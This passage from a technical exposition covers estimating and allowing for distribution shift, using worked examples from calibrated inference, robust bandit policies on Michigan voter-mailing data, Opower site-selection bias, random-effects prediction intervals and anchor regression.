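where θ̂ is the average of the estimates weighted by their precision, σ²_bet is the weighted average squared distance of the estimates from θ̂, and t is the 97.5% quantile of Student's t distribution with K − 1 degrees of freedom. (A linear transformation first removes any correlation between the estimates.)

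For example, five equally precise regressions estimate that the discount sells 10, 12, 13, 14 and 16 extra loaves. The average is 13, σ_bet is 2 and t is 2.78, so the interval is 13 ± 2.8. If each estimate has a standard error of 1 from sampling alone, the ordinary interval for the average is 13 ± 0.9. The spread of the estimates implies a δ of about 2.2, which explains part of the widening. The rest comes from having only five estimates from which to calculate δ.

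The method relies on the agreement assumption that all K estimators would give the same answer with unlimited, undistorted data. The analyst cannot establish this from the data and has to justify it from knowledge of the subject. If it is false, the estimates also differ for reasons unrelated to distortion, and the interval becomes too wide. This happened in a simulation in which one of eight regressions left out a necessary variable. When the assumption held, the calibrated intervals covered the true value much more often than standard ones, especially for large n and small m.

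A distortion that affects every estimator alike is more dangerous. If the entire log comes from an unusually hot summer, all five regressions may overstate the effect of the discount by the same amount, and comparing them would not reveal the error. Disagreement in reward-model ensembles also fails to reveal errors that all the models share. The random-weight model makes such a uniform error improbable for uncorrelated estimators, but real shifts often have a single cause. Jeong and Rothenhäusler acknowledge that coverage can be too high or too low when a distortion affects some parts of the distribution more than others.

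The theory also assumes that the distortion, like sampling error, shrinks as 1/√n, and the resulting intervals do too. Deployment shift is normally constant in size. Jeong and Rothenhäusler believe the method is useful in that case, but they leave the formal analysis to others. Also, their interval is for the undistorted population, but the bakery's second town may be another distorted version of it. If the two distortions are independent and equally strong, the variance of the gap is σ²(1/n + 2/m), and the interval for n = 1,000 and m = 500 needs to be about 29% wider again.

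In a test on the grades of 649 Portuguese students, Jeong and Rothenhäusler ranked seven factors by the size of their effect in each random half of the data. The top factor was the same in both halves 10% of the time with one randomly chosen regression per half, and 21% with ten pooled regressions. This shows that pooling makes conclusions more stable, but because both halves came from the same records, the test provides little evidence about performance in a new population.

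*Conformal-DRO* (2026) also treats the distribution as random. Its ambiguity set is meant to cover the distribution that will generate the next outcome, rather than an estimate of one fixed distribution. The guarantee holds on average over such distributions, so it applies to a new environment only if the same random process produced both that environment and the calibration data.

### Estimating the shift in an unseen context

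An analyst with data from several known settings can relate the shift to something observable. Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) do this in *When Environments Shift* for a vehicle that plans its path among moving obstacles. They write that "without any prior knowledge, it is not possible to know the distribution shift", and they use an observable feature of the surroundings, such as traffic density, to provide that knowledge.

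A generative model learns how errors in predicting the obstacles' movements depend on this feature. During use, the vehicle measures the feature, generates 500 to 1,000 synthetic errors for its current value, and computes a conformal threshold from them. It then adds a margin for the distance r between the synthetic and real errors. Rahaman and colleagues estimate r from recordings of the current context if they exist. For a new context, they estimate it from pooled recordings of the nearest contexts they have seen.

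They tested the method in a simulated two-lane corridor with two obstacles. Ten environments differed in where the obstacles were heading, and the feature was the obstacles' average sideways speed. They trained the generative model on every second environment. With a coverage target of 90%, intervals calibrated once on the original data led to frequent safety violations when the vehicle planned its whole path at the start. Using synthetic errors without the extra margin also led to violations. With the margin, coverage met the target in all ten environments and the vehicle was almost always safe. Adaptive methods, which adjust their intervals as outcomes arrive, guarantee coverage only on average over time, whereas Rahaman and colleagues wanted protection in each run.

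The failure without the margin is evidence that modelling the shift does not remove the need to allow for errors in the model. But the test favoured the substitute data, because four of the five environments that the generative model had not seen lay between two that it had, and the fifth was one step beyond the range. For a new context, the estimated r compares synthetic errors with real errors from neighbouring contexts, so it is reliable only if the errors change smoothly with the measured feature. In a context far outside the range, or one that differs in something the vehicle does not measure, the true r could be much larger than the estimate. The obstacles may also change their behaviour again in response to the vehicle's new plans, a case that Rahaman and colleagues leave to future work.

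## A mailing policy tested across 101 Michigan cities

When a log covers many places, an analyst can set some aside and measure how much they differ from the rest. In *Distributionally Robust Batch Contextual Bandits*, Si, Blanchet and colleagues (2021) did this with records from a Michigan election and used the result to choose the radius of a KL ball.

### Four letters and no letter

The data come from an experiment on social pressure that Gerber, Green and Larimer ran before the primary election of August 2006. They cover 180,002 voters in 101 cities, each from a different household. Each voter had a 10 in 18 chance of receiving nothing and a 2 in 18 chance of receiving each of four letters:

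- **Civic** asked people to do their civic duty.
- **Monitored** told them that researchers would observe whether they voted.
- **Self History** listed the household's own voting record.
- **Neighbors** added the neighbours' records and warned that the neighbours would learn who had voted this time.

The Neighbors letter raises turnout most, so a policy chosen only to maximize turnout would send it to everyone. To make the choice harder, Si and colleagues subtract a fixed amount for each action. The reward is 1 for a vote and 0 otherwise, minus 0.30 for sending nothing and 0.32, 0.34, 0.36 or 0.38 for the letters in the order above. These amounts are close to the average turnout under each action, so treating everyone alike gives an average reward of about zero. A policy can do better only by choosing the right people for each letter.

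The policies are small decision trees that ask two yes-or-no questions about each voter, for example whether the person was born before 1943 and whether they voted in the 2000 primary. The robust version looks for the tree with the highest worst-case expected reward over all distributions P with KL(P, source) ≤ δ. For a given tree, this worst case equals

the largest value, over α ≥ 0, of −α · log E[exp(−reward/α)] − α · δ,

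where E is the average under the source distribution. The formula replaces a search over distributions with a search over the single number α. In the worst case, each record has a weight proportional to exp(−reward/α), so people who did not vote count for more.

Policy-induced shift is a minor problem here, because the experimenters assigned the letters at random and the log holds about 20,000 records for each letter. The main difficulty is that voters in different cities differ in age and voting history, and even similar voters in different cities may respond differently to the same letter, perhaps because of education or occupation, which the data do not include. Si and colleagues therefore trained each policy on 100 cities and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for all 101 cities.

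### Estimating a radius from held-out cities

To estimate the size of the shift, Si and colleagues split the training cities at random, with 20% in one part and 80% in the other, and computed the divergence between the two parts. They used the fact that KL divergence separates into two terms:

KL(held-out, rest) = KL between the inputs + average KL between the outcomes given the inputs.

The second term averages over the held-out voters. Suppose half of these voters are over 50, compared with 40% of the rest. That difference contributes 0.020. Suppose also turnout is 45% among the older held-out voters and 25% among the younger ones, compared with 40% and 22% for the same age groups elsewhere. The divergences for the two age groups are about 0.005 and 0.003, which average 0.004. The total is 0.024, most of it from the difference in age.

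With real data, the input term is infinite if some combination of characteristics occurs only among the held-out voters. Si and colleagues avoided this by sorting birth years into five groups and household sizes into four. They computed one divergence for age, household size and sex together and another for voting history in six past elections, then added the two. For the outcome term, they fitted a logistic regression of voting on the inputs in each part of the data and compared the predicted probabilities.

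They repeated the random split 100 times, and about 90% of the estimates were below 0.2. The log's size alone would have given a very different radius. To cover the mean reward of one fixed decision with 95% confidence, the sample-size rule for KL balls gives 3.84/(2 × 180,002), or about 0.00001. Even if one counts only the 20,000 records of a single letter, the radius is about 0.0001, which is 2,000 times smaller than 0.2. (The sample-size rule takes the two arguments of the divergence in the opposite order, but this makes almost no difference for such small radii.)

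### What a radius of 0.2 allows

When everyone gets the same treatment, the reward has only two possible values, so the worst case is easy to calculate. The table assumes average turnout equals each treatment's cost, which is 30% for sending nothing and 38% for the Neighbors letter.

| Radius | Lowest turnout, nothing sent | Worst-case reward | Lowest turnout, Neighbors letter | Worst-case reward |
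|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 29.8% | −0.002 | 37.8% | −0.002 |
| 0.1 | 11.3% | −0.187 | 17.5% | −0.205 |
| 0.2 | 5.0% | −0.250 | 10.1% | −0.279 |
| 0.3 | 1.3% | −0.287 | 5.2% | −0.328 |
| 0.4 | 0.0% | −0.300 | 1.7% | −0.363 |

The sample-size radius allows turnout to fall by 0.2 percentage points, while the estimated radius allows it to fall by 25 points or more. The second fall is so large because the estimated radius includes every difference between groups of cities, even those that hardly affect turnout, and the worst case uses the whole radius to reduce the reward. In the age example, overall turnout is 35% in the held-out cities and 29.2% in the rest. The divergence between these two rates is only 0.008, but the full radius is 0.024, which would let turnout fall from 29.2% to 19.6%.

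The two treatments in the table have the same average reward, but sending nothing has the better worst case at every radius from 0.1 upwards, and its lead grows to 0.063 at a radius of 0.4. At that radius almost nobody votes in the worst case, so the cheapest action has the highest reward. This explains why Si and colleagues found that the robust policy for 0.4 was nearly degenerate. One of its trees sent a letter only to the very old or to people in large households, and nothing to almost everyone else. They explain that too large a radius favours the action whose reward varies least. This effect comes from the ball and the costs, and is not evidence that letters work less well in new cities.

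### Scores in the left-out cities

Si and colleagues scored each policy on the voters in the left-out city who had received the treatment the policy would have chosen, weighting each voter by one over the probability of that treatment. The table summarises the 101 scores.

| Score | Ordinary policy | Radius 0.1 | Radius 0.2 | Radius 0.3 | Radius 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.0386 | 0.0458 | 0.0368 | 0.0397 | 0.0383 |
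| Spread (standard deviation) | 0.0991 | 0.0989 | 0.0895 | 0.0864 | 0.0863 |
| Worst city | −0.2844 | −0.2321 | −0.2314 | −0.2313 | −0.2312 |
| 5th percentile | −0.1104 | −0.1007 | −0.0785 | −0.0677 | −0.0677 |

The robust policies did better than the ordinary policy in bad cities and about as well on average. The best mean, at a radius of 0.1, is 0.007 above the ordinary policy's, which is less than the standard error of about 0.01 for a mean over 101 cities. At a radius of 0.3, the 5th percentile is 0.043 above the ordinary policy's.

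Some of this improvement may come from how the scores are measured. A voter who received a particular letter has a weight of 9, and a voter who received nothing has a weight of 1.8, so the score of a policy that sends letters is much noisier. In a city of average size, about 1,780 voters, the standard error is about 0.034 for a policy that always sends the Neighbors letter and 0.015 for one that sends nothing. With 200 voters, the standard errors are 0.10 and 0.04. As the radius grows, the policy sends fewer letters, so the spread of its scores would narrow even if all cities were identical. Estimating the noise in each city and subtracting it from the spread would show how much of the improvement is real.

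The worst city's score is also of little use for choosing between the radii, because it is about −0.23 for all four. This suggests that turnout there was very low and no treatment would have done well. The ordinary policy may have scored −0.28 because it paid for letters that had little effect there, although noise in a small city could also produce a gap this large.

### Checking the estimate against the cities

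The scores provide a rough check of the 0.2 figure. Since the policy at a radius of 0.4 sends nothing to most voters, a city's score is approximately its turnout minus 0.30. The worst city's score corresponds to a turnout of about 7%, which has a KL divergence of 0.16 from the average of 30%. The 5th percentile corresponds to a turnout of about 23%, which has a divergence of 0.011. For a policy of sending nothing, a radius of 0.2 would have covered the turnout in all 101 cities, and a radius of 0.011 would have covered all but about five. These figures include the noise in the city scores, so the radii needed were probably smaller.

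The sample-size radius fails the same check. It allows for a turnout 0.2 points below average, but in a fifth of the cities the score was at least two points below zero. An organisation that relied on this radius would have expected to lose at most 0.002 per voter, but in those cities it would have lost at least ten times that.

The estimate of 0.2 was large enough for average turnout, but the procedure that produced it has several biases, which do not all act in the same direction.

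Pooling cities makes the estimated divergence too small for a single new city, because differences between the cities in each group average out. If cities were equally large and varied independently, the squared difference between the averages of 20 and 80 cities would be about one-sixteenth of that between one city and all the others. For small shifts, KL divergence is proportional to the squared difference, so the divergence for a single city would be about 16 times the pooled one. The full factor can't apply here, because it would raise the estimate from 0.2 to 3.2, meaning that a typical voter's characteristics would be about 25 times as common in that city as elsewhere. A few large cities probably account for much of the pooled divergence. The pooled estimate is still clearly too low for the policy's test, which was on single cities.

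Sampling noise makes the estimate too large, since two samples from the same distribution always differ a little. The two input terms compare 40 and 64 combinations of characteristics. With about 36,000 voters in one part and 142,000 in the other, noise alone would add a negligible amount, roughly 0.002. For a single city with 200 voters, the same formula puts it at about 0.25, more than the whole estimated radius. An analyst who doesn't pool the cities therefore has to correct for noise, or at least leave out the smallest ones.

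Grouping birth years and household sizes lowers the estimate because it discards differences within each group. Adding the divergences for demographics and voting history can bias the result in either direction if the two are related, though Si and colleagues consider the relation weak.

**The outcome term** largely misses differences in how voters in each city respond to the letters. The regressions, as the appendix describes them, predict voting from a voter's characteristics without a term for the letter received. If the Neighbors letter raised turnout by 12 points in some cities and 4 in others, the regressions would reflect this only faintly, because more than half of the voters received nothing. These differences matter more than differences in overall turnout because they change which treatment is best, whereas low turnout lowers the reward of every treatment.

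Two later papers focus on what matters for the decision. Xu and Yang (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Treatment Effect*, use only past data from the source to estimate a treatment's effect in another place or period. They minimise the worst-case squared error of the predicted effect over a Wasserstein ball. Each person in the log either received a given letter or did not, so the data cannot show how one person's outcomes with and without it are related. Xu and Yang therefore compute an optimistic and a pessimistic version. Avery, Pendse and Jensen (2025), in *Uncertainty Sets for Distributionally Robust Bandits Using Structural Equation Models*, instead change the shape of the ambiguity set. A structural equation model specifies how each variable depends on others, so an analyst can allow the age distribution to change, for instance, without also allowing turnout to collapse among voters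 of every age.

### "A managerial decision"

Si and colleagues write that choosing the radius is more a "managerial decision rather than a scientific procedure" and depends on the decision maker's aversion to risk and view of the new environment. They do not claim that 0.2 is correct. They also suggest training policies at several radii, comparing their rewards and deciding how large an "insurance premium" is acceptable.

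In the Michigan data, this premium was very small. Expected reward without a shift hardly changed for training radii between 0 and 0.4, and the worst-case reward at a test radius of 0.2 stopped improving once the training radius reached about 0.2. In a separate simulation with three actions, a policy trained at 0.2 had a better worst case than an ordinary one at every test radius from 0.02 to 0.4. The exact radius seems to matter little in these examples, but in the voting study this is partly because the costs make all treatments about equally good on average. A policy that sends some people nothing instead of a letter therefore loses little reward, and the policy trained at 0.4 had almost the same mean score as the ordinary one. Where one treatment is clearly better on average, unnecessary caution could reduce the average reward substantially.

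The remark about managers combines a question of fact with a question of preference. The factual question is how much turnout varies between Michigan cities, which the left-out cities can partly answer. The preference is whether to protect against the worst city in twenty or the worst in a hundred, and how much average reward to give up for that protection. The 90% figure is a share of random splits of the same cities, not the probability that a new city lies within the radius, so it does not settle this choice. How closely one can estimate that probability depends on the number of cities, not on how many voters each contains.

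A campaign manager must separately judge whether the new environment resembles the old ones. The 101 tests are directly relevant to another Michigan city in the same election, but none of them covers a presidential election, another state or a population that has already received such letters several times. A manager who expects larger differences in those cases has a reason to choose a larger radius, but cannot determine from the Michigan data how much larger it should be.

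## Experiments repeated at many sites

The Michigan letters went out in 101 cities, all before the same election. Programmes more often spread from place to place over several years, and the places that adopt them first may not be typical of those that follow. In *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation*, Allcott (2015) examined a case in which very large early trials predicted later results badly for this reason.

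Opower, an American company, mails Home Energy Reports to electric utility customers. Each report compares a household's electricity use with that of 100 nearby homes of similar size and gives advice on saving energy. By February 2013, 58 utilities had tested the reports in 111 randomised trials with 8.6 million households. Some utilities ran several trials with different groups of customers, and Allcott counts each trial as a site.

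He had records from 508,295 households at the first ten sites, where the reports reduced electricity use by about 1.7% in the first year. He used these records to predict the average saving at the next 101 sites, whose results he also had. To allow for differences between households, he tried two standard adjustments. One re-weighted the early households to resemble the later ones, and the other assumed a linear relation between household characteristics and savings. The predictions were 1.67% and 1.92%, but the actual average was 1.26%. In a national programme, errors of this size would overstate the first year's savings by 560 to 920 million dollars.

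The linear adjustment made the prediction worse. Homes with electric heating saved about one percentage point more than others, and they were more common at the later sites (36% against 12%), so the adjustment raised the prediction when it should have lowered it. Across the 101 later sites, predicted and actual savings were uncorrelated.

Allcott found several reasons why the early sites did better. Utilities often started with their heaviest users, who have more electricity to save, then extended the programme to other customers. Utilities in richer and more environmentalist areas adopted it earlier, and their customers responded more strongly. For-profit utilities mostly joined later, and the programme had smaller effects on their customers, perhaps because those customers trust them less. Characteristics of the utilities explained just under a third of the decline in the programme's effect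 over time.

More households at the first ten sites would not have corrected this error, because the later sites were different.

### The random-effects model

Meta-analysis, the statistical combination of several studies, has a standard model for results that differ between sites:

estimate at site j = μ + u_j + e_j.

Here μ is the overall effect, u_j is site j's true deviation from μ, with variance τ², and e_j is its sampling error, with variance s_j². Sampling error is the estimation error at a single site and shrinks as the site enrols more people, but u_j does not. Because u_j is the difference between one environment and the average of all environments, τ describes the typical size of the deployment shift when a programme moves to a new site.

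To estimate τ², one subtracts the variation that sampling error would produce from the variation actually observed. If every site has the same sampling variance s², then

estimated τ² = variance of the site estimates − s².

The 111 Opower estimates had a standard deviation of 0.45 percentage points and an average standard error of 0.18. Treating all the standard errors as equal gives τ² = 0.45² − 0.18² = 0.17, or a τ of about 0.41 points, so most of the variation came from differences in the true effects between sites rather than from estimation error.

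When standard errors differ, analysts often use Cochran's Q, the sum of (estimate_j − average)²/s_j² over all K sites, where the average gives each site a weight of w_j = 1/s_j². If the sites have the same true effect, Q is about K − 1. A larger value points to real differences, and a common estimate of their variance is

τ² = (Q − (K − 1)) / (Σw_j − Σw_j²/Σw_j),

or zero if this is negative. For Opower, Allcott's Q test rejected equal effects with a p-value below 0.001.

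Many published analyses report only a confidence interval for the mean effect μ. Higgins, Thompson and Spiegelhalter (2009), in *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis*, distinguish inference about this mean from inference about the whole distribution of effects, and argue that analyses often leave out the results that matter most. *Beyond prediction intervals in meta-analysis* warns that readers sometimes mistake the confidence interval for a measure of how much effects vary, when it shows only how precisely the mean is estimated.

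Someone about to start the programme at a new site needs a prediction interval. The simple version that Higgins and colleagues proposed is

estimated μ ± t · √(τ² + SE²),

where SE is the standard error of the estimated mean under the random-effects model and t is the 97.5% quantile of Student's t distribution with K − 2 degrees of freedom. Without real differences between sites, τ² would be zero and the interval would shrink towards a point as data accumulated. Otherwise it can never become narrower than about ±1.96τ.

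### Ten sites of 10,000 people

Suppose ten sites each measure an outcome for 10,000 people. Individual outcomes have a standard deviation of 0.3, and the estimated τ is 0.03. An analyst who pools all 100,000 people and ignores the sites gets a standard error of 0.3/√100,000 = 0.00095 and a 95% interval of about ±0.002.

In the random-effects model, the sampling variance at each site is 0.3²/10,000 = 0.000009, a hundredth of τ² = 0.0009. The squared standard error of the mean is (0.0009 + 0.000009)/10 = 0.000091. With eight degrees of freedom, t is 2.306, so the prediction interval is

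± 2.306 × √(0.0009 + 0.000091) = ± 0.073.

This interval is almost 40 times as wide as the pooled one. The table shows what happens with other numbers of people and sites if the estimated τ stays at 0.03. The interval for the mean uses K − 1 degrees of freedom.

| Sites × people per site | Pooled, disregarding sites | Mean over sites | New site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 25,000 | ±0.0019 | ±0.048 | ±0.144 |
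| 10 × 10,000 | ±0.0019 | ±0.022 | ±0.073 |
| 10 × 1,000,000 | ±0.0002 | ±0.021 | ±0.073 |
| 100 × 1,000 | ±0.0019 | ±0.006 | ±0.060 |

With a hundred times as many people at the same ten sites, the pooled interval is ten times narrower, but the prediction interval stays the same to three decimal places. Spreading the original 100,000 people over 100 sites narrows the prediction interval to ±0.060, close to the limit of ±0.059. With four sites, the prediction interval is twice as wide as with ten. The number of sites limits precision here, much as the number of records does for a single source distribution.

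The number of sites also limits how precisely one can estimate τ. If site effects are normally distributed, an estimate of 0.03 from ten sites has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.021 to 0.055. With 100 sites, the interval is 0.026 to 0.035. According to *When should meta‐analysis avoid making hidden normality assumptions?*, the t distribution in the prediction interval is an ad hoc allowance for this uncertainty, and the prediction interval assumes that site effects are normal. If a few sites respond very differently from the rest, the prediction interval may miss them.

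*Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis* advises caution even when the interval's average coverage is about right. That average is over many possible sets of sites. In the example, if the true τ is 0.03, about one in eleven sets of ten sites will give an estimate of 0.02 or less. The prediction interval is then at most ±0.048 and covers at most 89% of new sites, but the analyst cannot tell from the ten sites that the estimate is too low.

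The average saving across Opower's 111 sites was 1.31%. If we again treat the sites' standard errors as equal, the sampling error of this average is about ±0.03 percentage points, while a 95% prediction interval for another site runs from about 0.5% to 2.1%. A utility deciding whether the reports are worth their cost needs the prediction interval. Si and colleagues' divergence estimate for Michigan measured the same kind of variation, but for whole distributions of voters rather than a single effect.

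### The worst of K sites

A simpler bound does not assume a normal distribution. Suppose a policy's loss has been measured at K sites and will be measured at one more. If the K + 1 sites are exchangeable (every ordering of their results is equally likely), the loss at the new site exceeds the largest of the first K losses with probability at most 1/(K + 1). This follows from the rank argument behind split conformal prediction.

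For 95% confidence that a new site's result will fall below the highest seen, 1/(K + 1) must be at most 0.05, so the number of sites, K, must be at least 19. Ten sites give only 91% confidence, however many people each site contains, and 99% confidence requires 99 sites. For 95% confidence that the new result will lie between the lowest and highest seen, an analyst needs 39 sites.

These figures also show how much the normal prediction interval depends on its assumptions when there are few sites. With ten sites, the rank argument gives no 95% bound. The normal model gives one by extrapolating beyond the ten observed results. This is reasonable if site effects are normally distributed, but ten results are too few to check the tails.

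### Exchangeability and site selection

Exchangeable sites may differ greatly from one another. Exchangeability depends on how the sites in the data were selected. It holds if the analyst draws them at random from all the sites where the programme might run, but fails if sites with better results are more likely to come first.

Each of the first 11 Opower sites had a saving of at least 1.34%, after adjusting for how often the reports were sent. If sites had joined in random order, any later site would have had a 1 in 12 chance of falling below the lowest of those 11. About eight of the next 100 would then be expected to do so, but 67 did. Under random order, the probability of a split at least this extreme is about 1 in 60,000.

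Even without selection, the average of ten random sites would typically differ from that of the other 101 by about 0.15 points, given the standard deviation of 0.45 points between sites. The smaller of the two overpredictions was 0.41 points. A prediction interval based on the first ten sites would have allowed for ordinary differences between sites but not for the downward trend, because it is centred on the average of those ten.

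Selection of this kind is common. Allcott describes an evaluation of American job training in which the organisers approached 200 sites and 16 agreed to take part. He also describes two trials of surgery to clear the carotid artery in the neck, which admitted only experienced hospitals and surgeons with low death rates. Use of the operation nearly doubled after the trials reported good results. In later records, mortality was significantly higher at hospitals outside the trials, where drugs might have been better for some patients. In both cases the results may still have been valid for the sites that took part.

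Adding sites helps less if they join in the same selective way. Allcott predicted the 111-site average from the average of the first K sites to start and from the average of K random sites. The first K sites gave worse predictions than the random ones until only the last 10 to 30 sites were missing. Regression on characteristics of the utilities was unreliable with fewer than about 25 sites. With more sites it improved the prediction substantially, though random selection still did better.

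Even the full set of 111 sites is a selected sample. Applying their average saving to all 882 large American utilities gives a national first-year saving of $1.80 billion. Allcott's regression lowers this to $1.45 billion by adjusting for measured ways in which the utilities that had joined still differed from the rest. He warns that unmeasured differences may bias the lower figure too. Sampling sites at random would avoid the problem, but it requires utilities to cooperate even though they may have little interest in the programme.

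### Predicting outcome shift from input shift

An analyst with results from only one site cannot estimate τ from them, but may know something about the people at the new site, such as their ages and incomes. Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024), in *Beyond Reweighting*, tested whether measured differences between sites in such inputs reveal how much the outcome will change for unmeasured reasons.

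Jin and colleagues used two projects in which many laboratories repeated the same psychology experiments. Many Labs 1 tested 13 well-known findings at 36 sites, and the Pipeline project tested 10 hypotheses about moral judgement in 29 populations. In total, they analysed 680 studies from 65 sites. For every pair of sites, they used the full data from one and only the inputs from the other to predict the second site's estimated effect, and recorded whether a 95% prediction interval contained it.

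Intervals that assumed no shift covered too few of the results. Intervals that adjusted for age, gender, education and similar inputs also covered too few, and sometimes even fewer, because they understated the remaining uncertainty. The distribution of outcomes given the inputs evidently differed between sites, even though the laboratories followed the same protocol. Jin and colleagues also cite a study of welfare-to-work experiments in which differences in measured inputs explained less than 10% of the discrepancies between sites.

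They then compared the sizes of the two shifts on a common scale. The input shift is

t_X = √( average over inputs of (difference in means / standard deviation)² ).

The outcome shift t_Y|X is the difference in effects that remains after adjustment, divided by the standard deviation of the part of individual contributions to the effect that the inputs do not explain. If half of the participants receive a treatment, a treated person contributes twice their outcome and an untreated person minus twice theirs, so the average contribution is the treatment effect. On this scale, t_Y|X was usually smaller than t_X, and pairs of sites with a larger input shift tended to have a larger outcome shift.

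This suggests a margin that the analyst can compute without any outcomes from the new site:

adjusted effect ± t_X · s,

where s is the standard deviation of the unexplained contributions. If two sites differ by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2 standard deviations in average age, income and education, t_X is √0.03, or 0.17. With s = 3 points on the outcome scale, the margin is 0.52 points.

These intervals reached 95% coverage for most hypotheses. Worst-case intervals based on a KL ball did too, but they were much wider, even though Jin and colleagues had calibrated the ball's radius with data. When results for other hypotheses from the same sites were available, they could estimate the usual ratio of t_Y|X to t_X and use it in place of 1. Coverage was then close to 95%, and the intervals were nearly as short as those from the true ratios.

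Jin and colleagues explain the pattern with the random-weight model behind calibrated inference. In that model, the distortion has the same strength for every average, so how much the measured inputs move shows how strong it is. The outcome usually moves less because part of its variation comes from the random assignment of treatments, which the experimenters keep the same across sites.

The simple margin covered close to 95% of new results in these two projects, but the model does not guarantee this. With many uncorrelated inputs, the model makes the ratio of the two shifts approximately normal with a standard deviation of at most 1. In the least favourable case, a margin of t_X · s therefore covers only 68% of new results, and 95% coverage would require nearly twice that margin. Jin and colleagues note that multiplying normal quantiles by a factor such as 0.75 is reasonable for their data,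 which gives 1.47 for a 95% interval.

Sampling noise also contributes to both measures. Two samples of 100 people from the same population typically give a t_X of about 0.14. Including this noise is correct when the aim is to predict another site's estimate, as it was here, but the relation between the two measures is then partly due to sample size. With very large samples at each site, the margin would depend almost entirely on real differences between populations.

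The relation also applies only to some kinds of shift. The laboratories were trying to reproduce the same study, so the differences between them had many small causes. Jin and colleagues do not expect the random-shift model to hold when recruitment changes, for instance from university students to middle-aged people. Opower made this kind of change when it expanded from heavy users in environmentalist areas to other customers.

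### Anchor regression

With several training sites, an analyst can also use the differences between them to choose a better predictor. Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, propose a method for predicting an outcome y from inputs x with a linear rule xᵀb. An anchor is a variable from outside the system that accounts for some of the variation in the data, such as the site or the period. If the anchor is the site, the method chooses b to minimise

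average squared error within sites + γ × average squared site error,

where a site's error is the mean of its prediction errors, and the first term uses deviations from that mean. With γ = 1, the two terms add up to the ordinary squared error, so the method is ordinary least squares. A larger γ puts more emphasis on rules that are right on average at every site.

Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that this objective equals the worst-case expected squared error over a set of shifts, if the variables follow a linear model and each shift adds some amount to them. The differences between the training sites determine the directions of these shifts, and γ determines their size. *Deconfounding and Causal Regularization for Stability and External Validity* (2020) describes γ as a multiplier on the observed heterogeneity. The multiplier applies to squared shifts, so γ = 4 protects against shifts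 twice as large as those typically seen.

For example, suppose bakeries predict sales from the number of people passing the shop. In suitable units, each extra passer-by adds one sale. On market days, more people pass and they are keener to buy, so a regression that omits market days overstates the effect of passers-by. Let the day-to-day variance be 1 for passers-by and 2 for the other influences on sales, and let their covariance be 1. The average number of passers-by varies between sites with variance 1. The best slope for a given γ is then 1 + 1/(1 + γ). The table shows the expected squared error at a new site whose average number of passers-by differs from the overall mean.

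| Shift at the new site | γ = 1 (slope 1.5) | γ = 4 (slope 1.2) | γ without limit (slope 1.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.25 | 1.64 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 1.50 | 1.68 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 1.80 | 2.00 |
| 5 | 7.50 | 2.64 | 2.00 |

The typical shift between the training sites is 1, and ordinary least squares does best at that shift. At a shift of 2, the slope for γ = 4 does best. The slope of 1.0, which is the true causal effect, has the same error at every shift, but it is the least accurate rule at sites that resemble the training data.

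The sites thus provide a unit for measuring the shift, but the user still has to choose the multiple, and more days of records at each bakery give no reason to reduce it. The worst-case guarantee holds even if the site also affects sales directly or through hidden causes, although the analyst can then no longer recover the causal effects.

### Directions that no site has shown

The guarantee covers only the kinds of difference that occur among the training sites. If all the bakeries charge the same average price, no choice of γ protects against a new site with higher prices. The averages of K sites can differ from one another in at most K − 1 independent directions, so with ten sites and 50 inputs, there are at least 41 independent directions in which the averages do not differ.

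Kostin, Gnecco and Yang (2025), in *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified*, calculate how well any method can do in this situation. In their linear model, the inputs shift between sites but the true coefficients stay the same. The training data determine those coefficients only in the directions in which the sites have differed. In other directions, many values fit the data equally well, because hidden causes could account for the rest of the observed association. Kostin and colleagues therefore take the worst case over both the possible shifts and every model consistent with the training data.

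For a new site, the unseen directions add at most

γ′ · (C + ‖b_unseen‖)²

to the expected squared error. Here γ′ is the square of the largest shift in those directions, b_unseen is the part of the chosen rule that uses them, and C is the largest size that the undetermined part of the true coefficients could have. The data do not supply C. The user has to assume a limit on the true coefficients, since without one the worst case is infinite.

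In the bakery example, suppose the true coefficient of price could lie anywhere between −1 and 1, so C = 1, and the fitted rule uses 0.5. If prices at the new site are 2 units higher, the error from price can be as large as (1.5 × 2)² = 9. A rule that leaves price out has a worst-case error of (1 × 2)² = 4. Kostin and colleagues show that for large shifts in unseen directions, the best rule ignores those directions. For smaller shifts, it gradually uses more of the information in them, because leaving out a useful input also adds error.

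No rule can avoid the term γ′C², which grows in proportion to γ′. But for shifts in directions already seen, the lowest achievable worst-case error levels off as the shift grows, as it does for the causal slope in the table. More records from the same sites do not reduce C, but a new site with different prices could.

Kostin and colleagues tested this with measurements of gene activity in single cells. In each of 28 problems, they predicted the activity of one gene from the three genes most strongly correlated with it. The training data combined ordinary cells with cells in which the experimenters had switched off one of the three. When the test cells had the same gene switched off, anchor regression and a related method did best. When some test cells had a different gene switched off, both did worse than ordinary least squares. The rule designed for unseen directions then did better than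 either method, and its advantage grew with the share of test cells that had a different gene switched off.

This result is encouraging for the new rule because the gene data need not follow the linear model behind the theory. It also shows the risk of raising γ as a precaution, which would have protected the user against one kind of shift but made the predictor less accurate under another.

An analyst who can add one more site therefore has to choose between an unusual site and a random one. An unusual site, with prices that no other bakery charges, can show how sales respond in a new direction. But sites chosen for being unusual are not a random sample of the places where the bakery might open, and the prediction interval and the rule of 19 sites both require a random sample.

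## Data that drift over time

A bakery with only one site can treat each year of its log as an environment. Differences between past years then give some idea of how much next year may differ from them. But unlike sites, years come in a fixed order, and the decision always applies to a year after the last one in the log.

Suppose the share of busy days in five successive years was 60%, 64%, 69%, 72% and 77%. If the years were exchangeable, next year's share would have a 1 in 6 chance of exceeding all five. But the share has risen by about 4 points a year, so next year's will probably be around 81%, which would exceed all five. The average over the whole log is 68%, with a 95% margin for sampling error of only about ±2 points.

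The shift grows with time. Shares one year apart differ by 3 to 5 points, much of which could be noise, while shares three years apart differ by 12 or 13. An owner who signs a three-year flour contract therefore needs a larger allowance than one who revises the order every year.

### How far back to look

One remedy for drift is to use only the most recent w records. Mazzetto and Upfal (2023), in *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift*, split the error of such an estimate into two parts:

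d(last w records, today's distribution) ≤ statistical error + drift error.

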